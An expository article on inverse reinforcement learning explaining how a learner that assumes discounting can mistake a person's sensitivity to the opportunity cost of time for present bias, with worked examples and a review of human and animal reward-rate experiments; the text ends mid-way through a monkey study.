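# Mistaking sensitivity to the cost of time for present bias in inverse reinforcement learning

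## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about time?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function (a numerical description of how much an agent values each outcome or action), and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but hard to specify for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. IRL instead starts with demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them.

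The largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, according to their *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a Google Maps project. Researchers there fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations raised route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists use a close relative of IRL, dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to policies with no close precedent, such as a large cut in a car tax.

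Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a robot copying a demonstrator only needs a reward function that helps it copy. But if a system is supposed to learn a person's preferences, its reward function has to match them.

### From a choice to a preference

Suppose a woman walks past a noodle shop to reach a vegetarian café further down the street. A friend who sees this will conclude that she likes the café better. The friend assumes, among other things, that she knew the noodle shop was open and that people mostly go where they want to go. An IRL system needs such assumptions made explicit in a behavioural model, which describes how an agent's reward function produces its choices.

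Boltzmann rationality, one of the most common models of choice, assumes that people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(αQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward expected after the action, with each part weighted by its delay, and α measures how reliably the person chooses. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the probability of errors approaches zero.

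To infer a reward, the learner runs this model backwards. Suppose the woman picks the café on three days out of four and α is 1. The difference in Q is the logarithm of the odds, which are 3 to 1, so the café is ahead by about 1.1. The learner can infer only differences from choices, so it has to assume one of the values. If it assumes that the noodles, available on the spot, are worth 5, then the café is worth 6.1 as seen from the noodle shop's door. Because the café is a walk away, that 6.1 is the value of the meal multiplied by a weight for delay. If the learner assumes a weight of 0.9, the meal itself must be worth about 6.8. With a weight of 0.5, it must be worth 12.2. The woman's choices are the same in both cases, but changing the assumed weight from 0.9 to 0.5 nearly doubles how much she appears to like the food.

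More days of watching her make this choice would not help, because many different pairs of reward function and planning process generate the same behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that anyone who wants to infer the reward therefore has to assume something about the planning. If the assumed behavioural model differs from how the person really chooses, the model is misspecified. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats all departures from good planning as random error may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

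In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) analysed the three standard behavioural models in the field. They found that the Boltzmann model is robust to moderate misspecification, but that none of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that sets how fast the weight on future reward falls.

### Discounting and preference reversal

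A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay. The literature mostly uses two forms. Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, so the weight falls by the same proportion in every unit of time. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1+kt), where k measures apparent impatience. This weight drops steeply at first and flattens out later.

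The difference shows up when people face the same choice at two different delays. Evans and colleagues use the choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then the choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days.

An exponential discounter compares 100γ^t with 110γ^(t+1). Dividing both by γ^t leaves 100 and 110γ, so the choice doesn't depend on t and never switches as the payments get closer. The discounter takes the $110 if γ is above about 0.91 per day and the $100 if it is below.

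A hyperbolic discounter's choice between two rewards can depend on how far away they are. With k = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2, or 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/31 and 110/32, or 3.23 and 3.44, and the person prefers the $110. The two are worth the same when the $100 is nine days away, so the person prefers the $110 before that point and the $100 after it, although the offer hasn't changed. Switching from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both come closer by the same amount is called a preference reversal. It requires fairly steep discounting; with these sums, a hyperbolic discounter whose k is below 0.1 always prefers the $110. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, a result that Skalse and Abate trace to work by the economist Robert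 Strotz in the 1950s.

Dollars make the arithmetic easy but are a slightly misleading example. Discounting applies to utility, the good or bad experience itself, and not to the dates of payments, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias*. A person with money in the bank can spend today regardless of when payments arrive, so they should take the stream of payments worth more at the going interest rate.

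### What present bias adds to impatience

Someone can be extremely impatient without ever going back on a plan. Crawford (2012), in *Behavioural Economics*, considers a person who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week. If this person discounts exponentially, they must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26, so their impatience is consistent over time.

Present bias is more specific. A person with present bias gives extra weight to the immediate, which leads them to abandon plans they made earlier. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30, with one time step between each event and the next. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, while staying away is worth 0, so the person buys the membership. One step later, the exercise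 is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is now better.

Economists usually write present bias in a simpler form than the hyperbola. Immediate utility has weight 1, and utility after any delay x has weight βδ^x, with β below 1 for a present-biased person. The extra impatience therefore affects only choices between now and later. With β = 0.7 and δ close to 1, the person prefers 100 units now to 110 tomorrow (100 against 77), but prefers the 110 if both options are pushed back a month (77 against 70). A present-biased person may or may not foresee the bias.

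Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, prefer "present-focused" for the wider pattern in which people choose ice cream for today and kale for tomorrow, because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. They also point out that choices can be inconsistent over time even when preferences are consistent. For instance, a person who fears that the other party may never deliver has good reason to favour what is available now.

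O'Donoghue and Rabin think that present bias is easy to detect. Suppose a man cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today. Under exponential discounting, he would give a day one year from now a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, and nobody cares that little about next year. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over short delays is evidence of present bias. This seems right as an argument against exponential discounting, but inferring present bias also requires knowing that the man does care less about tomorrow. An observer who only sees him refuse to wait does not know that. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that economists sometimes attribute behaviour to present bias when it has other causes. They single out habits, mispredicted tastes, the pleasure of anticipation and reactions to news, but not the cost of time.

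### Reward per unit of time

A plumber with a full order book can take one-hour jobs that pay 60 or three-hour jobs that pay 120. In a nine-hour day the short jobs bring in 540 and the long ones 360, so she takes the short ones. She is maximising her reward rate, which is her total reward divided by total time over everything she does, and she values money at four o'clock as much as money at two.

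A reward rate is total reward divided by total time. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026), which studies learning when actions differ in duration, gives the example of a driver who covers a stretch of road at 20 kilometres per hour, then the same distance at 40. The average speed is a little under 27, not 30, because the slow leg takes twice as long. Similarly, an option that takes a long time weighs heavily in a reward rate even if its reward is large.

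The three-hour job is unattractive because of its opportunity cost of time, meaning what the agent would have earned elsewhere during the time an option takes. Three hours of short jobs would have brought the plumber 180, and the long job pays 120. The cost depends on her circumstances. If the only calls that day are one short job and one long one, and she can do only one of them, the hours have no other use and she should take the 120. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, describe maximising reward rate as a prominent standard of good choice in behavioural ecology, neuroscience, economics and AI. In ecology, this standard goes back to the study of foraging, where an animal that lingers over one meal gives up the chance of others.

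A reward rate is total reward divided by the time taken, so every unit of reward counts the same whenever it arrives. A discount function instead gives each reward a weight that depends only on its delay. Skalse and Abate define discount functions broadly, as any rule that gives immediate reward the weight 1 and every later reward a weight between 0 and 1, but the reward rate still falls outside the definition, and they call averaging an alternative to discounting. If everything the agent might do takes equally long, dividing by time changes nothing, and the agent behaves as if it did not discount. Waiting for a bank transfer takes up none of a person's working hours, so someone who maximises reward rate takes the $110 that arrives tomorrow, while a steep discounter takes the $100.

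In engineering, though, a discount factor often has nothing to do with impatience. In a task that never ends, the sum of rewards grows without limit, and a γ slightly below 1 keeps it finite. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting in such tasks a "crutch" for the real aim, long-term average performance. According to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), once γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is best under discounting is also best for average reward. So a discounting model could in principle reproduce the plumber's choices, but it would have to include every later job in her working life. If the model covers only a single choice, a γ close to 1 yields the opposite prediction, that she will take the 120.

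### What the learner cannot see

An IRL system that sees the plumber turn down the three-hour job for the one-hour job must explain why she took the smaller, sooner reward. She may dislike long jobs, she may be impatient for the money, or she may have chosen carelessly, in which case her choice is noise. It may also be that three hours of her time are worth more than 120. The last explanation is the true one, but most learners have no way to reach it. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023), earlier IRL methods assumed that the person discounts future rewards and that the learner already knows the discount factor. The paper presents a method for agents that maximise average reward instead, but this remains a minority approach. Skalse and Abate still described exponential discounting as the usual assumption in 2025, and Rawat and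 Rust report that researchers often treat the discount factor as known.

What the learner infers depends on which explanations its designers allow. If γ is fixed near 1, the learner must infer either that she finds the long job unpleasant enough to cancel out the extra 60 or that she made a mistake. If it can fit γ to her choice, it needs a value below about 0.71 per hour, which would absurdly make a reward tomorrow worth less than a four-thousandth of the same reward today. A hyperbolic curve with any k above 1 per hour fits her choice without implying anything so extreme about tomorrow, so the learner infers that the plumber is present-biased. Inferring the bias jointly with the reward, as Evans and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this error if the candidate explanations leave out the value of time.

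Economics and psychology have often treated time in a similar way. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) observed that the standard economic model condenses all the motives behind choices over time into one number, the discount rate. Sutlief and colleagues complain that research on discounting often treats delay as if it devalued a reward by itself, without accounting separately for the time a person spends and the reward they earn elsewhere. In their analysis, the choices of someone who maximises reward rate fit a discount function that is partly hyperbolic, so they could be mistaken for present bias.

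## Why does someone who maximises reward rate look present-biased?

A freelancer repeatedly chooses between the same two jobs. The quick job takes one hour and pays £60, and the big job takes three hours and pays £150. After either job, he does an hour of other work before choosing again. Like the plumber in the previous section, he cares only about his reward rate.

In the busy season, the hour of other work pays £40. If he always takes the quick job, he earns £100 every two hours, or £50 an hour. If he always takes the big job, he earns £190 every four hours, or £47.50 an hour, so he takes the quick job. In the slack season, that hour pays only £20. He would then earn £80 every two hours from quick jobs, or £40 an hour, and £170 every four hours from big jobs, or £42.50 an hour, so he takes the big job.

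His tastes and the two jobs are the same in both seasons, but an observer who saw only the offers and his choices would probably conclude that he is impatient in the busy season and patient in the slack one.

The freelancer's choice changes when his other work pays £30 an hour, because both policies then yield £45 an hour. The big job pays £90 more than the quick one and takes two hours longer, so it also pays £45 for each extra hour. Sutlief and colleagues prove the general rule: a person who maximises reward rate should take the larger, later option if the extra reward divided by the extra time is more than the best overall rate they can achieve. The freelancer should therefore take the quick job in the busy season, when his best rate is £50 an hour, and the big job in the slack season, when it is £42.50. If he compared only the jobs' own hourly pay (£60 for the quick job and £50 for the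 big one), he would take the quick job in both seasons, which would be a mistake in the slack season.

### The value of an option

To see what kind of discounting this behaviour resembles, it helps to work out what each job is worth to him at the moment he chooses. Let r_in be the reward from the option and t_in the time it takes. Let r_out be the outside reward and t_out the outside time, meaning what he earns and how long he spends between finishing one job and choosing the next. His overall rate, if he always takes this option, is

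ρ_g = (r_in + r_out) / (t_in + t_out)

The outside can include any number of other activities that occur at random. r_out and t_out are then averages over everything that happens between one opportunity to take the option and the next.

Sutlief and colleagues define the value of an option as the immediate payment, taking no time at all, that would leave the overall rate the same. Call this payment v. If the freelancer received v each time instead of doing the job, he would earn v + r_out in every t_out hours. Setting that equal to the overall rate gives (v + r_out)/t_out = ρ_g, so v = ρ_g·t_out − r_out. The definition of ρ_g also implies that r_in + r_out = ρ_g·t_in + ρ_g·t_out. Combining the two gives

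v = r_in − ρ_g·t_in

An option is therefore worth its reward minus the cost of the time it takes, with each hour priced at the overall rate. In the busy season, the quick job is worth £60 − £50 = £10. As a check, if he received £10 immediately and then did an hour of other work at £40, he would earn £50 an hour, the same as from quick jobs.

This formula is simple, but ρ_g itself depends on r_in and t_in, which makes it hard to see how the value changes as an option takes longer. Replacing ρ_g with its definition gives

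v = (r_in·t_out − r_out·t_in) / (t_in + t_out)

Now divide the top and bottom by t_out, and write ρ_out for the outside rate, r_out/t_out:

v = (r_in − ρ_out·t_in) / (1 + t_in/t_out)

The top of the fraction subtracts the opportunity cost of the job's time, ρ_out·t_in. The bottom scales down what is left, and does so more the longer the job is relative to the outside time. Sutlief and colleagues call the amount lost through this scaling, t_in·(ρ_g − ρ_out), the apportionment cost, because it depends on how a person's time divides between the option and everything else. The freelancer's sums are as follows.

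| Season and job | Yield per hour | Opportunity cost | Apportionment cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, quick | £50 | £40 | £10 | £10 |
| Busy, big | £47.50 | £120 | £22.50 | £7.50 |
| Slack, quick | £40 | £20 | £20 | £20 |
| Slack, big | £42.50 | £60 | £67.50 | £22.50 |

The apportionment cost is the less familiar of the two. Suppose the hour between jobs is unpaid bookkeeping. Doing a quick job then doesn't displace any other paid work, so its opportunity cost is zero. But it still delays the next job by an hour. Quick jobs now yield £60 every two hours, or £30 an hour, so the hour he spends on a job costs him £30, all of it apportionment cost. If jobs came up only once every hundred hours, that hour would cost him about 60p.

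### Where the hyperbola comes from

When the freelancer earns nothing outside the job, ρ_out is zero and the value becomes r_in/(1 + t_in/t_out). This is the reward multiplied by the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1+kt), with t = t_in and k = 1/t_out. One hour of bookkeeping between jobs gives a k of 1 per hour, and ten hours give a k of 0.1 per hour. Here k depends only on the time between jobs, although psychologists often interpret it as a trait such as patience.

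Behavioural ecologists noticed a version of this result long ago. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, recount that foraging theorists supposed an animal picks the option with the highest r/(ITI + t), where ITI is the fixed interval between trials. Multiplying every option's value by ITI doesn't change their order and gives r/(1 + t/ITI), a hyperbola with k = 1/ITI. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* derives the same form by assuming that even an "immediate" reward takes a small time m to collect, which makes k equal to 1/m.

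Psychologists had reached the hyperbola by looking for a curve that fitted the choices of animals and people. George Ainslie at first divided reward by delay, which makes a reward infinitely valuable as its delay approaches zero. James Mazur fixed this by putting 1 + kt in the denominator. Ainslie later told an interviewer that "it never became fully clear how to interpret this 1". Sutlief and colleagues offer an interpretation for someone who maximises reward rate. If times are measured in units of the outside time, t_out, then the 1 is the outside time itself and t_in/t_out is the time the option adds.

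If the person does earn something outside, the curve is still a hyperbola, but it sits lower. The value formula can be rewritten as

v = (r_in + r_out) / (1 + t_in/t_out) − r_out

The fraction has the same k as before, 1/t_out, but it now applies to everything earned in a cycle, and the outside reward is subtracted afterwards. The option therefore loses value faster relative to its own reward. Its value reaches zero when it yields the same reward per hour as the outside, and turns negative if it takes any longer. The standard function 1/(1+kt) never reaches zero and has no term for opportunity cost, so a researcher who fits it to such choices can match the steeper fall only by raising k.

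In one case that Sutlief and colleagues plot, an option gives a reward of 4 and takes 4 units of time, and the outside gives 0.7 over 3 units of time. The option is worth about 1.31, roughly a third of its reward. Here k should be 1/t_out, or 0.33, but the standard function gives that value only when k is 0.51. For very short delays, the fitted k is too high by a factor of 1 + r_out/r_in, and the error grows as the delay gets longer. So the more reward someone gets outside the option, the more impatient they seem.

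Uncertainty about risk can also produce a hyperbolic curve, so the curve alone doesn't prove that someone is maximising reward rate. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show this in *Why wait?*. Suppose a reward has the same chance of disappearing in every hour that a person waits for it, but the person doesn't know that chance. The reward is likely to survive a long wait only if the chance is low, so the person discounts less per hour over long delays than over short ones. For one natural choice of distribution, averaging over the possible risks gives exactly 1/(1+kt), where k is the average risk.

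Tannira and Bettencourt argue that a decision to wait depends only on the difference between the reward's proportional growth rate and the person's discount rate. Slower growth therefore affects choice in the same way as steeper discounting, and a measured discount rate mixes the two. They count the opportunity cost of waiting among the things that slow a reward's effective growth. On their account, this cost can matter much more over short periods than the risk of dying before the reward arrives, which is far too small to explain the impatience experimenters usually measure.

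### Large rewards and losses

Experimenters regularly find that people seem to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. Economists usually list this magnitude effect as an anomaly because a discount function is supposed to depend on delay alone. Someone who maximises reward rate would show it too. In the busy season, a £60 job that takes an hour is worth (60 − 40)/2, or £10, to the freelancer, which is 17 percent of its pay. A £600 job of the same length is worth (600 − 40)/2, or £280, which is 47 percent of its pay. Both jobs cost him £40 of other work, but that is two-thirds of £60 and only a fifteenth of £600. If his other hour were unpaid, both jobs would be worth half their pay and the effect would vanish.

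The sign effect is the finding that people seem to discount losses less steeply than gains. Suppose the freelancer has to spend an hour on a task that ends with a £60 penalty. The formula gives (−60 − 40)/2, or −£50, so the penalty keeps 83 percent of its size, compared with 17 percent for a gain of £60. The lost hour of other work makes a gain smaller and a loss bigger. Sutlief and colleagues point out that the difference disappears when the outside rate is zero. If time outside the task were unpleasant enough to make that rate negative, people would seem to discount losses more steeply than gains.

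These predictions are useful because they specify when each effect should grow or shrink. Finding that the effects exist is weaker evidence, since other explanations predict them too. Tannira and Bettencourt, for example, derive the sign effect from dread, without using the value of time spent elsewhere. If waiting for a loss is itself unpleasant, postponing the loss adds to the harm, which offsets some of the benefit of having it later. With enough dread, people would rather get the loss over with at once.

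### Preference reversals and recurring delays

The freelancer can also appear to reverse his preferences. Suppose clients start sending their files late, so that every job begins with half an hour of unpaid waiting. Quick jobs now pay £100 every two and a half hours, or £40 an hour, while big jobs pay £190 every four and a half hours, or £42.22 an hour. He switches to big jobs, and if the clients become punctual again, he goes back to quick ones.

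This looks the same as the choice between $100 and $110 in the previous section, but he switches because the waiting has made his time less valuable. The big job still pays £45 for each of its two extra hours, but the waiting cuts what he could otherwise earn in each of those hours from £50 to £40. A wait of a little over 13 minutes per job is enough to change his choice.

With the half-hour wait, the quick job has a value of zero, because £60 for an hour and a half is £40 an hour, the same as his other work pays. If the wait grew to an hour, both jobs would have negative values, so he should turn them both down and stick to his other work if he can. If he had to take one, he would still pick the big job.

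Sutlief and colleagues conclude that a preference reversal is a sign of irrationality only if it happens at a different delay from the one that maximises reward rate. They also think that people and animals do fall short of this standard, by being too impatient. Their conclusion about reversals is correct for the quite specific situation they analyse, in which the person always comes back to the same choice, so a delay added to an option is added to every future cycle as well. Many animal experiments work like this, because the animal faces the same pair of options trial after trial.

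A single delay, however, doesn't change his choice. Suppose the clients are punctual as usual in the busy season, but one morning there is a half-hour wait before either job. If the freelancer takes the quick job, he has £100 after two and a half hours. He then goes back to earning his normal £50 an hour, so after four and a half hours he has £200. If he takes the big job, he has £190 at that point. The quick job still puts him £10 ahead, as it would without the wait, because he loses the same half hour whichever job he takes.

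No single choice can affect an average taken over an unlimited future. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers this a major practical weakness of maximising the long-run average, because anything temporary becomes irrelevant. The usual remedy is a stricter standard called bias optimality (unrelated to present bias). *Optimal Nudging* (2015) explains that a bias-optimal policy achieves the best long-run average and also collects as much reward as possible before earnings settle at that average. The freelancer's £10 is a temporary gain of this kind. Charging each job £50 for every hour it takes leaves £10 for the quick job and nothing for the big one. A half-hour wait takes another £25 off each, so the gap between them is still £10.

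So the freelancer changes his choice when a delay becomes a regular part of his work, but not just because a reward has come closer, which is the change present bias is supposed to cause. He also keeps to his plans. Suppose every job in the busy season begins with the half-hour wait, and he has decided on the big job. After the wait, he could still switch to the quick job and earn £100 over the next two hours. At his overall rate of £42.22 an hour, he would earn about £84 in the two hours after that, for a total of £184. The big job and the hour of other work after it bring £190 in the same four hours, so he sticks with the big job. Someone who discounts hyperbolically, and steeply enough to make the same choices at the start, would switch to the quick job after the wait.

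This doesn't conflict with the result that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) states that result for discount functions that depend only on how far a reward is from the present. The freelancer instead compares whole cycles of work, and the hyperbola only summarises how those comparisons come out when he picks a job. Halfway through the wait, the delay to his pay is shorter, but the length of the whole cycle hasn't changed.

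He might still drop a plan if his circumstances changed. If the busy season arrived just as he was about to start a big job, he would take a quick one instead, because his time would be worth more. Someone who didn't know what his other work paid could easily mistake this for a loss of willpower.

### Delays that leave a person free

So far, every job or wait has stopped the freelancer from earning anything else, but many delays don't have this effect. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lawyer who bills clients by the hour on weekdays and doesn't work at weekends. A long queue for lunch on a Tuesday costs the lawyer fees if it cuts into the time for seeing clients, but a long queue on a Saturday doesn't.

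Suppose the freelancer's jobs in the busy season no longer need his attention. He hands over a file, a client's software processes it for one hour or three, and he keeps earning £40 an hour from his other work while it runs. Sutlief and colleagues show that the opportunity cost then drops out of the formula, leaving a value of r_in/(1 + t_in/t_out). The quick job is worth £30 and the big one £37.50, so he takes the big job even though his other work still pays the same.

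The apportionment cost is still there, because the next offer doesn't arrive until he finishes the current job. If new offers kept arriving in the meantime, he would lose nothing from the delay and would take whichever job paid more, as with the bank transfer in the previous section.

Sutlief and colleagues use the distinction to explain why people often seem more patient than other animals. Animals in experiments usually have to sit through each delay with no other way to earn a reward. People usually answer questions about hypothetical sums and delays, and it is often unclear whether they should imagine giving anything up while they wait. People discount much more steeply when they have to wait for real rewards.

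But the same distinction limits what the cost of time can explain. According to Namboodiri and colleagues, most people prefer $100 now to $105 in a month, but prefer $105 in a year and a month to $100 in a year. Because people can work as usual during the month of waiting and the offer comes only once, someone who maximises reward rate would take the $105 both times. Something else must therefore explain the reversal.

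## Do people and animals actually maximise reward rate?

Someone who maximised reward rate perfectly would often look present-biased, but people who look present-biased aren't necessarily maximising it. Experimenters test this by giving people or animals a limited amount of time, making them wait out every delay, and comparing their choices with the ones that would have earned the most. People and animals respond to the cost of time in these tasks, but they also make systematic mistakes, most often by taking the smaller, sooner reward too readily.

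### Five yen or twenty

Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006), in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, had 20 healthy men choose repeatedly between 5 yen and 20 yen. Each reward appeared on a screen as a square of 100 patches, some of them black. To get the money, a man had to fill in all the black patches, at about ten per 1.5-second step, so he could judge the wait from their number. The small reward took roughly 1 to 4 seconds and the large one roughly 4 to 14, and the delays changed on every trial. The screen then showed the reward for 1.5 seconds before the next trial began. Each man had 700 steps, or 17 and a half minutes, so a longer wait for one reward left less time for others. All the men had practised for at least that long beforehand.

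For each man, the researchers plotted the delay to the large reward, D_L, against the delay to the small one, D_S, and drew the indifference line, along which he was equally likely to choose either reward. An exponential discounter is indifferent when 5γ^D_S = 20γ^D_L. Only the difference between the delays matters, so the line has a slope of 1. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 5/(1+kD_S) = 20/(1+kD_L), which gives D_L = 4D_S + 3/k, a line with a slope of 4.

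The average slope was 1.1. Schweighofer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model that includes both exponential and hyperbolic discounting. The fit was purely exponential for 14 of the 20 men, in between for four and closer to hyperbolic for two. They also calculated which line would earn the most money, without assuming either kind of discounting. Its slope is exactly 1, and someone following it would wait for the large reward whenever that takes less than 6.93 seconds longer than the small one.

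They concluded that people can switch to exponential discounting when it earns them more. But the discount factor they fitted, 0.77 per second, makes little sense as a time preference. At that rate, a yen one minute away would be worth less than a six-millionth of a yen now. The men also had no reason to prefer earning yen sooner, because they received all their money at the end.

### The same line from the cost of time

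Someone who doesn't discount, but knows what their time is worth, would have the same indifference line. If they earn ρ yen per second on average, then by the rule from the previous section they should wait for the extra 15 yen if the additional delay is less than 15/ρ seconds. Their indifference line is therefore D_L = D_S + 15/ρ, which has a slope of 1.

His average earnings per second depend on his cut-off, so the cut-off has to be consistent with the earnings rate it produces. Suppose he accepts up to 6.93 extra seconds. With the delays in this task, he then takes the large reward on about 52 percent of trials. On average, he earns 12.76 yen per trial and takes 5.89 seconds, including the 1.5 seconds when the screen shows the reward. That is about 2.16 yen per second, and dividing 15 yen by that rate gives 6.93 seconds again.

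Maximising reward rate produced a hyperbola in the previous section because the freelancer faced the same pair of jobs every time. Taking the big job now meant taking it in every later cycle, which changed his overall rate. In the yen task, each trial has its own delays, and a single choice hardly affects the average rate. Waiting another second therefore means giving up the same amount of money on every trial, so an option's value falls in a straight line as its delay grows.

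Suppose the small reward takes 3.5 seconds and the large one takes 12. Including the 1.5 seconds afterwards, the small reward yields 1 yen per second and the large one 1.48, so a rule based only on the current trial picks the large one. But waiting the extra 8.5 seconds brings only 15 more yen, and a man earning 2.16 yen per second would make about 18 in that time, so he should take the 5 yen and move on to a better trial.

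With only one pair of reward sizes, no amount of data from this task could distinguish the exponential discounter from the man who prices his time. An exponential discounter with k = 0.20 per second has the same cut-off, because the logarithm of 4 divided by 0.20 is 6.93. Rare trials with different rewards would distinguish them. If the choice is between 5 yen and 40, the man who prices his time will wait up to 35/2.16, or about 16.2, extra seconds for the additional 35 yen. The exponential discounter will wait only 10.4 extra seconds, because his choice depends on the ratio of the rewards, not their difference. For 5 yen against 10, the exponential discounter will wait longer, accepting 3.5 extra seconds while the other man accepts only 2.3. These trials have to be rare because common ones would change the average rate and move every other cut-off.

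The men earned 1,840 yen on average, or 1.75 yen per second. This was about 90 percent of the best possible total, roughly 2,030 yen, given that the task rounded every delay up to a whole number of steps. Without the rounding, they could have earned about 2,270 yen, or 2.16 yen per second.

Some of the shortfall may have come from impatience. Schweighofer and colleagues adjust for the gap between trials and give the best line a decay rate of about 0.25 per second, close to the average of 0.26 they fitted to the men. But the gap follows both rewards, so it should cancel out of the difference in delay. Without the adjustment, the best rate is 0.20, and men with a rate of 0.26 would have given up on the large reward once it took 5.3 seconds longer than the small one, more than 1.5 seconds too soon.

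### Changing the rewards and the gaps

In *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, Bixter and Luhmann (2013) ran a version of the same task with American students, who earned points. In one experiment, 47 students chose between 5 points and either 12 or 24. In another, 25 students chose between 5 points and 20, with either 1 or 6 seconds between trials.

The experiment with the gaps is a good test of whether people consider the reward they give up by waiting. The rewards and the delays before them are the same in both groups, so someone with a fixed discount function should make the same choices in either group. For someone who maximises reward rate, a longer gap lowers the reward they can earn per second, so they give up less by waiting and the larger reward becomes more attractive. The students' choices differed in this direction. Those with the short gap preferred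 the larger reward for 46 percent of the possible pairs of delays, and those with the long gap for 67 percent.

They did not move far enough, though. Bixter and Luhmann calculated the cut-off that would earn the most in each condition, and from those cut-offs we can work out how often the larger reward was the better choice.

| Choice and gap between trials | Pairs of delays where the larger reward was better | Pairs where students preferred it |
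|---|---|---|
| 5 or 12 points, 1.5 seconds | 56% | 40% |
| 5 or 24 points, 1.5 seconds | 82% | 53% |
| 5 or 20 points, 1 second | 78% | 46% |
| 5 or 20 points, 6 seconds | 100% | 67% |

The students chose the smaller reward too often in all four conditions, but Bixter and Luhmann estimate that the students' decision rules would have earned 92 to 96 percent of the maximum. A wrong choice loses little reward when the two options are nearly equally good, so high earnings are fairly weak evidence that someone is choosing by the right rule.

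The students' indifference lines are harder to explain, because their slopes were only about a half. Exponential discounting and the cost of time both predict a slope of 1, and hyperbolic discounting predicts between 2.4 and 4.8, depending on the rewards. A slope below 1 means that adding the same delay to both options shifts a person's preference towards the smaller reward, the opposite of the reversal that present bias produces. Bixter and Luhmann suggest that the students paid more attention to the longer delay because it varied more, or because it belonged to the more attractive reward. They also suggest that the students may have been comparing the difference in points with the difference in time, and not discounting at all.

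### Learning the delays by waiting

The students and the Japanese men could see how long each reward would take. In *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017) had people learn the delays from experience. They analysed 81 participants' choices between 5 cents and 10 cents, with delays that stayed fixed for a block of trials and then changed. The researchers calculated that the larger reward gave the higher reward rate in four blocks and the smaller reward in the other two.

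A model that maximises reward rate fitted the choices better than hyperbolic discounting did, but the typical participant took the option with the higher rate only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In another version of the task, where everyone received 5 cents first and then decided whether to wait for 5 more or move on, the typical figure was 60 percent. In both versions, the figure rose to 67 percent late in each block, when people had had more time to learn the delays.

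Many of these participants seemed too patient. In the two blocks where the smaller reward had the higher rate, about half had a fitted k too low for them to switch to it. As a result, people with steeper discounting tended to score slightly better on reward rate, although they didn't earn noticeably more.

Some of this excess patience may not have been a mistake. Seinstra and colleagues calculated reward rates from the delay and the five-second gap between trials, leaving out the two seconds each reward stayed on screen and the time people took to decide. In one of the two blocks, the smaller reward came after 3 seconds and the larger one after 15. Including the gap and the display raises these times to 10 and 22 seconds, plus the time to decide. Anyone who took more than two seconds to decide would have earned more by always choosing the larger reward. An observer can therefore misjudge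 what a person's time is worth by leaving out a couple of seconds, even in a laboratory.

### Monkeys in two kinds of task

Sutlief and colleagues read the evidence as showing that animals usually make nearly the best decision when accepting or rejecting a single offer, but take the sooner offer too often when choosing between two.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys two tasks in the same sessions. In one, a monkey chose between a small drink soon and a larger drink later, with delays of up to 6 seconds. The trial lasted equally long either way, because a shorter wait before the drink was followed by a longer wait after it, so the larger drink always gave the higher reward rate. The monkeys still chose as if a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

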